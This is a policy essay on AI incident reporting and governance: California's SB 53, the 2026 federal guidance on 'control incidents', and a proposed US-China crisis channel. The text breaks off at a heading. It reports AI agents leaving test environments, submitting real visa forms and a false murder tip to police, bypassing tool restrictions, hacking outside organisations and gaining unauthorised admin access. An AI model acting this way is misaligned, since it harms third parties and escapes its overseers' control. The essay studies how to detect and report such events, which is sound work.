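OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August, a month after its disclosure, it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it proposes that the law cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

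The word "could" would remove the need for an injury, which is the most important fix. But the proposal closely follows the last incident, at Hugging Face, and might cover little else. It would not obviously cover a model that sabotages its own developer's monitoring, or one that destroys data without reading it. In July the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and the proposed wording would not have covered that access alone. OpenAI may also have mixed motives, since it is already paying for stricter controls and its rivals may not be.

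Pho reports that Wiener sees the failure as evidence that Newsom was wrong to veto his original bill, SB 1047, and settle for a narrower law. Wiener has a strong case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own or important controls failed. That rule is harder to avoid than one that requires bodily injury. The rest of SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already had safety protocols and staff who could have stopped the test but let it continue.

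OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's 2026 session ended on 31 August, which left almost no time for amendments. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed the reporting of enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to secure. The law's procedure for updating itself does not cover this problem. By 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it has no such duty for "critical safety incident". Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments could quickly revise the limits themselves.

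The Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. The summary covers only incidents that meet the definition, so it could leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026. However, the office may accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. In October the federal government published guidance on control incidents, a category that depends on what an AI agent did without instructions rather than on whether anyone was hurt.

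## The US federal response of autumn 2026

Federal agencies published the guidance on 16 October 2026, the last of several steps the US government took within two weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that it followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. By mid-October the federal government had defined such incidents and the White House had demanded that developers report them, but no new federal law supported the definition or the demand.

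### Two weeks in October

On 4 October President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI. The administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, including models already on sale. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

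Within days, Anthropic gave the task force its first case by reporting that models it was testing had submitted forms to real websites, including visa applications to the State Department and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The task force's leaders replied with a public statement, printed in full on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They said that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process is "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

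The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026). Michael took on designing a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

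A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST is the federal standards institute, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also defends military networks, and CISA helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure. Their guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

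### What makes something a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits can be "explicit or implicit" and include anything meant to define the task or keep humans in charge.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys them and leaks files, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the leak is not primarily a control incident. The same applies to a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave on a secret signal. The distinction is sensible because the remedy for an attack is to keep attackers out, while the remedy for an uninstructed action is to change the model or its supervision. But investigators may need days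 to learn which one occurred, and a developer that waits for the answer before reporting will report late.

The federal definition does not require harm outside the company. An agent that switches off its developer's monitoring can qualify even if nobody outside the company notices. This is the largest difference from California's SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold but easily fits the federal definition.

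NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, taken from federal law, covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, as well as violations of law or of security and acceptable-use policies. The agencies describe a system or information as the "target" of a cybersecurity incident and an AI system as the "source" of a control incident. The same event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident.

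| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An agent obeys an attacker's hidden commands and leaks files | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's server unprompted | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with valid access makes a large payment nobody asked for | Yes | Only if it breaks a law or policy |

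A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. An agent's attempt to reach a forbidden server would probably qualify if a firewall blocked it. If the agent reached the server, the event would be a control incident even if the damage were trivial, because the definition is based on what the agent did.

On 20 October, one of the agencies, the NSA, issued a press release that described control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. Under the guidance, such incidents may have no effect on any outside party, and the relevant limits are the operator's, not the user's wishes. A company that followed the press release would report fewer events.

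### Five stages, and the missing scale

The guidance arranges ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; organisational readiness |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verifying containment before agents resume work |
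| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

Each developer should set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses before any occur. The agencies did not supply a common scale and list severity scores among the areas for future work. For now, two companies can score the same event differently, and an official who receives both reports will struggle to compare them. Nuclear experts also lacked a common event scale until they devised one in 1990, four years after Chernobyl.

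The gap matters because the definition depends on the word "significant". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the company's cases into four groups. In the most alarming, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In the mildest, it used link-shortening services to get round limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Claude evaded a restriction in both, and the definition leaves each company to decide whether the mild kind is significant. Johnson reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer.

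The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. On paper, this improves on the 1986 nuclear notification convention, which governments adopted without joint exercises. But a company can hold a drill alone, and it would then not learn whether a federal official would answer a call at night or know how to act on it.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarises the advice on evidence as keeping logs that nobody can quietly alter, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and writing an after-action report. Tamper resistance matters when the agent under investigation is capable and has access to the machines that store the logs. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests,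 because the volume of data is too great for people to read.

The guidance creates channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses. It also calls for senior executives to decide whether to pause or restart a project after staff have explained the risks to them. At OpenAI in July, such a briefing could have brought together the warnings that separate teams had seen before testing resumed.

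### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US non-immigrant visa application. Hoefer recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

The action was uninstructed, since nobody had told the model to use the live site and no attacker was involved. Anthropic had confined the task to a practice environment, and the model left it. The action's significance is more debatable because nothing came of it, but twenty submissions to a government system under false pretences seem significant enough. Hoefer also thinks the case looks much like a control incident.

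It is harder to say whether this was a cybersecurity incident. The State Department said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems, which suggests it was not. But the task force called the episode "unauthorized and fraudulent use", and the older definition includes violations of law and of acceptable-use policies. The distinction between source and target is clear in principle, but a single form on a public website can count as both.

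### A false tip about a murder

The Philadelphia case began with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site that collects tips from the public. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

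This case is harder to judge. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A lawyer could argue that the model did what Anthropic asked, since it had permission to choose its own tasks and broke no written rule.

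Most of this argument fails because of the word "implicit". Any employee would understand that the same instructions did not permit lying to the police about a murder, and the guidance lists unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example of a control incident. Without the word "implicit", a developer could reduce its incident count by writing vaguer instructions. The spam filter does not change the result, because it acted after the model had sent the message.

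The case also fits poorly with the document's intended audience. The test used a small model on short tasks rather than a highly capable agent on long ones, so a company might have concluded that the practices did not apply to its test.

### Where the time went

| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Anthropic detects it | Late September | Late September |
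| Anthropic tells the agency | 8 October | 7 October |
| Event to detection | About four to five months for the first, three to nine weeks for the rest | About nine to eleven weeks |
| Detection to notice | One to two and a half weeks | One to two and a half weeks |

The notice came 81 days after the tip, a delay Philadelphia's police called "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew anything had happened. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) had proposed that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Anthropic would have missed that deadline in both cases, but even if it had complied, the news would have reached Philadelphia more than two months after the tip, because the 24 hours start only when the developer discovers the incident.

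Better monitoring would therefore have saved more time than a stricter deadline. Software that looks for hacking may miss a completed web form because it resembles ordinary browsing. According to the passages in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch" such behaviour. The company could presumably trace an application from May only because it still had the records, which is an argument for keeping logs long after a test ends.

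Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed earlier in the year, and their effects were minor, so they are a low-stakes test of the notification system. A model that can send a police force a false tip without its developer noticing for ten weeks could also send one that detectives believe.

### A demand without a penalty

The task force said its demand was not optional but cited no statute. Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. The task force instead appealed to an agreement that AI executives signed with Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding". Developers have made a precommitment, but nobody has specified the trigger, because "immediately" leaves the starting point as unclear as "discovery" does in California's law.

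The demand and the guidance also cover different events. Michael's reporting system is to include jailbreaks and hacks by outsiders, while the guidance deals with agents that act on their own. The guidance has careful definitions but is voluntary, while the task force's demand has hardly any definitions. Michael could combine the two by February, and the agencies' definition would be an obvious starting point.

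Companies may comply even without a reporting law, because officials have other ways of hurting them. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for almost three weeks. Such pressure works best on companies that want something from the government. It is also unpredictable, and a developer that doesn't know what will anger officials may tell them less.

The voluntary practices appeared twelve weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but a binding duty would take longer. In 2022 Congress passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency has written the detailed rules. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) found key details still uncertain in September 2026, more than four years after the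 law passed.

### Why a company might say less

Hoefer points out that a good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those facts help other developers prevent the next failure, but they also give a plaintiff or prosecutor evidence, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The federal arrangement makes the conflict worse, because a developer that reports to the task force is in effect reporting to a possible opponent in court. The task force wants companies to report immediately, compensate for damage and "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement". One of its leaders, Ferguson, heads an agency that sues companies for unfair and deceptive practices.

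On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). That would protect the victims of attacks, but not the developers whose agents caused them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, adds that the existing US law on sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

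Protecting victims first is defensible, since they did nothing wrong. But control incidents often start inside a developer's own systems, where the developer may be the only witness. A narrow protection for near misses, like the one GovAI proposes, would do the public little harm, because a near miss by definition has not yet led to an incident that somebody could sue over.

### The people on the receiving end

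The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records and did not know it until Anthropic called. Outsiders in this position depend on the developer to detect the event, identify them and decide to tell them. The guidance helps by asking developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open channels through which outsiders can report a problem. Hugging Face lacked such a channel in July.

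These channels help only victims who notice something wrong and can guess which developer to contact. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair to the extent that the practices are voluntary and written mainly for developers. The guidance does not give a school or small business any right to an answer when it finds strange activity on its server.

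Affected parties can also disagree about how much to make public. The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public, but Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An agency with an unrepaired flaw has good reason to want it kept private for a while. Software companies long ago agreed to publish details of a flaw only after a fixed period for repairs, and AI developers could do the same.

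### A fusion centre

The October channels mostly carry information from companies to the government. Hersman, who formerly led the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, wants information to flow both ways. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, a permanent body in which officials and developers would share what they know about dangerous uses of AI.

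Hersman's main example is the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The government acted over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow, and the two sides had no shared facts or standard procedure. She compares the result to a "pickup game" in which the players made up the rules as they went. She expects the next such dispute to concern biology, where attacks are rare, the relevant intelligence is highly classified, and industry has no established way to exchange information with the government. A developer may be unable to judge how dangerous a new capability is without knowing which groups are trying to get it, and only intelligence agencies know that.

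Hersman's proposal, published in July before the task force existed, deals with misuse by people, so it would cover the events that the definition of a control incident leaves out. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes reporting, which is a formal notice about a qualifying event, from sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. Hersman is asking for sharing, while the federal government has now started on reporting.

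Part of this may already exist for cyberattacks. On the day Hersman's article appeared, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the government would formally bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about security weaknesses. A fusion centre would duplicate some of that work, but its work on biology would not overlap.

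The American precedent is also mixed. After the September 11 attacks, states set up dozens of fusion centres to share intelligence on terrorism, but a Senate subcommittee concluded in 2012 that they had produced little of value. Bringing agencies together does not guarantee that they will share useful information. A centre for AI would probably do better starting with a narrow job, such as regularly briefing cleared staff at each developer on biological threats, because both sides could soon tell whether the briefings changed any decisions.

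### Three proposals in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three large proposals, none of them yet law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with legal power over developers, which the October measures lack. They would also set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

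Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement would have done little about this year's incidents, many of which happened in tests before release. The Philadelphia tip came from a model that had been on sale for months, and an examiner looking for catastrophic risks would probably have approved it.

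The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, bears most directly on control incidents. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would not have to rely entirely on what a company noticed and chose to report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give victims a legal claim they may not have now, but candid reports would expose companies to more liability unless Congress also limited how plaintiffs could use them.

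Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not be in force until mid-2028 even if Congress voted for the draft immediately. Congress will not do so, and because its current term ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

### What existed before the summer

The guidance appeared a week after Anthropic's disclosures, but three agencies are very unlikely to have written and cleared it that quickly. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already told federal agencies to prepare for AI incidents. That November, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the government to build its capacity for incident response. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

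The practices also build on older standards. Many of them cite the matching item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which companies have used in some form since 2014, and they draw on NIST's general guide to responding to cyber incidents. A security team can therefore fit them into its existing procedures. The main new idea is the control incident, which the agencies needed because the older standards were written on the assumption that an attack comes from a person. As with the nuclear conventions of 1986, specialists had done much of the thinking beforehand, and the events of the summer gave officials a reason to finish the work.

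The task force, by contrast, was new, and it left out CISA, the agency with the most relevant contacts. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted this the day after the announcement. Four weeks later CISA was still missing, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without it the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA helped write the guidance and is one of the agencies meant to receive reports. Its exclusion separates the people who know the hospitals and power companies from those who will decide what to do in a crisis, but it could be added without a new law.

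The government thus moved fastest where it had prepared. It had drafted nothing comparable for incidents that cross borders, although an AI agent on the open internet can submit a form to a foreign ministry as easily as to the State Department.

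## A crisis line between the United States and China

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. The two countries lead in frontier AI, and they agreed to the channel before any AI incident had caused a crisis between them. Two months later, most of the details were still missing.

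### What the governments have settled

The proposal came through trade diplomacy. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The leaders met later that week but did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

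Each government included the commitment in its own summary of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House summary as referring to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese summary as referring to "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the American term, "super intelligence". The difference is probably harmless, but the two sides have not yet published a common term for the incidents they will warn each other about.

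In November Bessent said the channel would carry alerts about serious incidents, and that a new AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public documents did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert.

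Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel, and neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

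The United States and China have agreed in principle on a venue, but they have published no duty to use it, no trigger for using it, no shared vocabulary and no plan to practise.

### An intrusion nobody has claimed

AI agents have already entered foreign computer systems by accident. EconoTimes reports that in June, during training and evaluation, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia, as an American ally, could assume that the United States had not attacked it, but China would have less reason to assume this after a similar incident.

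Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computers that schedule ships and cranes at a large Chinese port, and cargo stops moving for a day. The agent works through rented servers in a third country. It belongs to an American company that is testing it, and the company has not noticed that the agent has left the test environment.

Without a crisis line, Chinese investigators see a skilful intrusion that seems to rely on an American model. It could be the work of American intelligence, of criminals using a commercial product, or of an AI agent that nobody is directing. The Chinese navy also uses the port, so military planners have to take the first possibility seriously. The foreign ministry summons the American ambassador, who knows nothing. Washington denies involvement, as it would even if it were responsible. China then begins probing American networks to find out whether more attacks are coming,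 and American analysts interpret the probing as preparation for an attack.

With a crisis line, a Chinese duty officer can send a short written message in the first hours, giving the time of the intrusion, the server addresses and the methods used. The officer accuses nobody and asks what the Americans can see. An American officer confirms receipt, which commits the government to nothing, and asks frontier developers to search their logs for those addresses. The next day, one developer finds a match and stops the agent. The American officer reports that the intrusion was unintended, says when it ended, and lists other machines the agent may have reached.

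Chinese investigators can verify this themselves by checking whether the activity stopped at the stated time and whether the listed machines show the same traces. A match would not prove innocence, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it off and invent an accident, but it would give Chinese leaders a reason to wait before retaliating. A piece published by Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, raises a similar concern that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation".

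The officers in this example do not need a shared threat model. One government might worry most about models escaping human control and the other about terrorists using them, and both could still ask whether an event was deliberate. But the exchange works only if the American government can find the answer. In July OpenAI took days to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so an honest first reply might be that nobody knows yet.

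### Moscow answered more often than Beijing

Rival governments have tried several kinds of crisis communication.

| Arrangement | What came before it | How it works | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Written messages between leaders | Used dozens of times |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Years of harassment and some collisions between the two navies | Rules, signals and an annual review | Reviews continued through bad years |
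| US–China presidential phone link, 1998 | Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996 | Calls between leaders | China's leader refused calls for days in 1999 |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Years of American requests | Calls between senior defence officials, by appointment | Worked in 2020, refused in 2023 |

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in full. The following June, the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, and each promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. They chose text over speech to give leaders time to think before replying. Operators tested the line around the clock.

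In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean, where the Soviet navy was watching. President Johnson used the hotline between Washington and Moscow to tell the Soviet government that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The message was useful even though the two governments backed opposite sides in the war.

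The Incidents at Sea agreement works at a lower level. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing and sometimes hitting one another. The agreement told captains to keep clear, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and gave crews coded signals to announce what they were about to do. Neither navy had to give up any waters. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended many other contacts. Incidents became less frequent, although two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

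The record between Washington and Beijing, which Freeman and McFarland (2026) review in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, is much worse. After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for several days. In 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and China's foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer the American ambassador. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, add that calls on the leaders' hotline also went unanswered that year. The two militaries had no direct telephone link until 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call on that link, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

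The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officials feared that Trump might start a crisis before the election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his counterpart and reassured him. Freeman and McFarland think China answered because it believed American military action might be close. If they are right, a Chinese official who feared an AI attack might answer too, though one case is weak evidence. Whether China answers also depends on whether the caller has information it wants, as Milley did. The caller in 2023 mostly wanted something from China.

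### Who answers, and how often

A line between leaders carries authority, but a president cannot tell whether a server log shows a malfunction. Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose placing the American end in the State Department, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because governments often cut military contacts first in a dispute. The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow for an emergency.

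Technical staff can help only if they are allowed to speak. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials below the top risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government, so nobody wants to reply until the leadership has decided on a position, which may take days. They support a text line that lets the recipient confirm receipt without giving a formal answer. This looks like the best compromise, since a junior officer could send the confirmation while ministers were still deciding what to say.

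The people at each end must also have matching roles. When the two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

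Regular use would help with both problems. Elmgren and Koh want officials to exchange technical information routinely so that they know one another before an emergency. They define an AI incident narrowly, as an event that endangers life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face attack would not meet that definition, just as it fell short of California's threshold, so officials would have to share most of the useful warnings through the routine exchanges.

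*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, goes further and proposes a standing body to write shared definitions, agree on notification procedures and review incidents. It models the body on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese military officers meet to discuss safety at sea. The agreement is a sensible model for what the body would do but not for making it last, because China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

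The role of private developers is the hardest to decide. The 1963 hotline connected governments that controlled their own missiles, whereas most of the facts about an AI incident would be in a company's logs. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in some of the working groups. Letting a company talk directly to a foreign government during a crisis seems unwise, since the company might contradict its own government or try to limit its liability. Developers would be safer reporting to their own government, which would pass on what the other side needs. But the line would then be only as fast as domestic reporting, and California gives developers 15 days to report an incident.

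Other countries have the same weakness. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Elmgren and Koh accept that the US and Chinese governments can see little of what happens inside their own companies, but argue that work on a crisis line should not wait because the line will take time to set up.

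### Objections to a line

An alert may reveal to a rival what a new model can do, which systems it got into and how slowly its developer noticed. A hostile government could also send false alerts to see how the other side reacts. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Officials could do this fairly easily in the port example, since server addresses and times are enough to begin a search, and the victim already has them. It becomes harder if the incident involves a dangerous capability that the other country lacks. The government would then probably share less, which would make the line less useful.

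A more damaging objection is that China may use silence as leverage. Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese strategists see crises partly as chances to show resolve and gain advantage, and that Chinese leaders compare hotlines to seat belts for speeding drivers because they think hotlines encourage the United States to take risks near China. They also note that China often returns to negotiating new channels after a crisis has passed, because the negotiations improve relations. China's agreement in September is therefore weak evidence that it will answer the line during a crisis.

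Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side gains much by withholding a channel when both feel exposed to the same risk, and they see signs that Beijing feels exposed. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. An accident that both governments want to end also differs from a dispute over Taiwan, in which China wants the United States to stop doing something. But the port intrusion could easily happen during such a dispute, when officials would need the line most and China would be most likely to ignore it. Unofficial contacts offer a partial backup, and Chatham House wants governments to build such back-channels in advance. In 2020, American defence officials learned of China's fears through unofficial meetings, which helped Milley know what to say.

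Critics could also say that a line lets leaders look responsible while avoiding limits on AI itself. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, and a communication channel would require him to give up almost nothing. During the Cold War, however, communication agreements did not stop governments from accepting limits. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, weeks after the hotline agreement, and Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on strategic weapons the day after the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. Better relations may explain both the communication agreements and the limits. Those limits also applied to explosions and missile launchers, which could be counted, whereas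 nobody yet knows how far AI development could go before it became dangerous.

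## An experiment on cooperation when the danger line is unknown

Under an AI agreement, companies and countries might have to pay for safety when nobody knows how much is enough. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. In their laboratory games, group members pay into a common fund, and they all suffer a loss if the total falls short. Barrett and Dannenberg had climate change in mind but did not tell the players. Mengesha uses the results to argue that the same uncertainty weakens cooperation on frontier AI safety.

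### Ten players and a spinning wheel

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and could buy the group up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Players kept whatever they did not spend, and every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. An equal share of the 150 was 15 chips per player, which cost €6.

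Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for real money.

Ten groups played each of four versions. In one, players knew the threshold and the loss from the start. In the others, a computerised spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold or both after the players had paid.

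| What players did not know | Groups that averted the loss | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Of the twenty groups that faced an unknown threshold, only four bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the best of them still had an 80 per cent risk of it. Each of the two failures with a known threshold happened because one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

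Not knowing the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation, probably because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of an equal share. Players always knew that missing the threshold would cost them something, so the experiment did not test what happens when the loss might be zero.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tried narrower ranges, all centred on 150. They ran three new versions with 300 more students and compared them with two from the earlier experiment.

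| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avert the loss | Average chips per group | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

With the range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not completely safe still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of averting the loss. They did this well even though ten players cannot split 155 chips equally, so reaching that total required some to buy 16 and others 15. When the range widened by only five chips on each side, cooperation broke down.

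### Why players hold back

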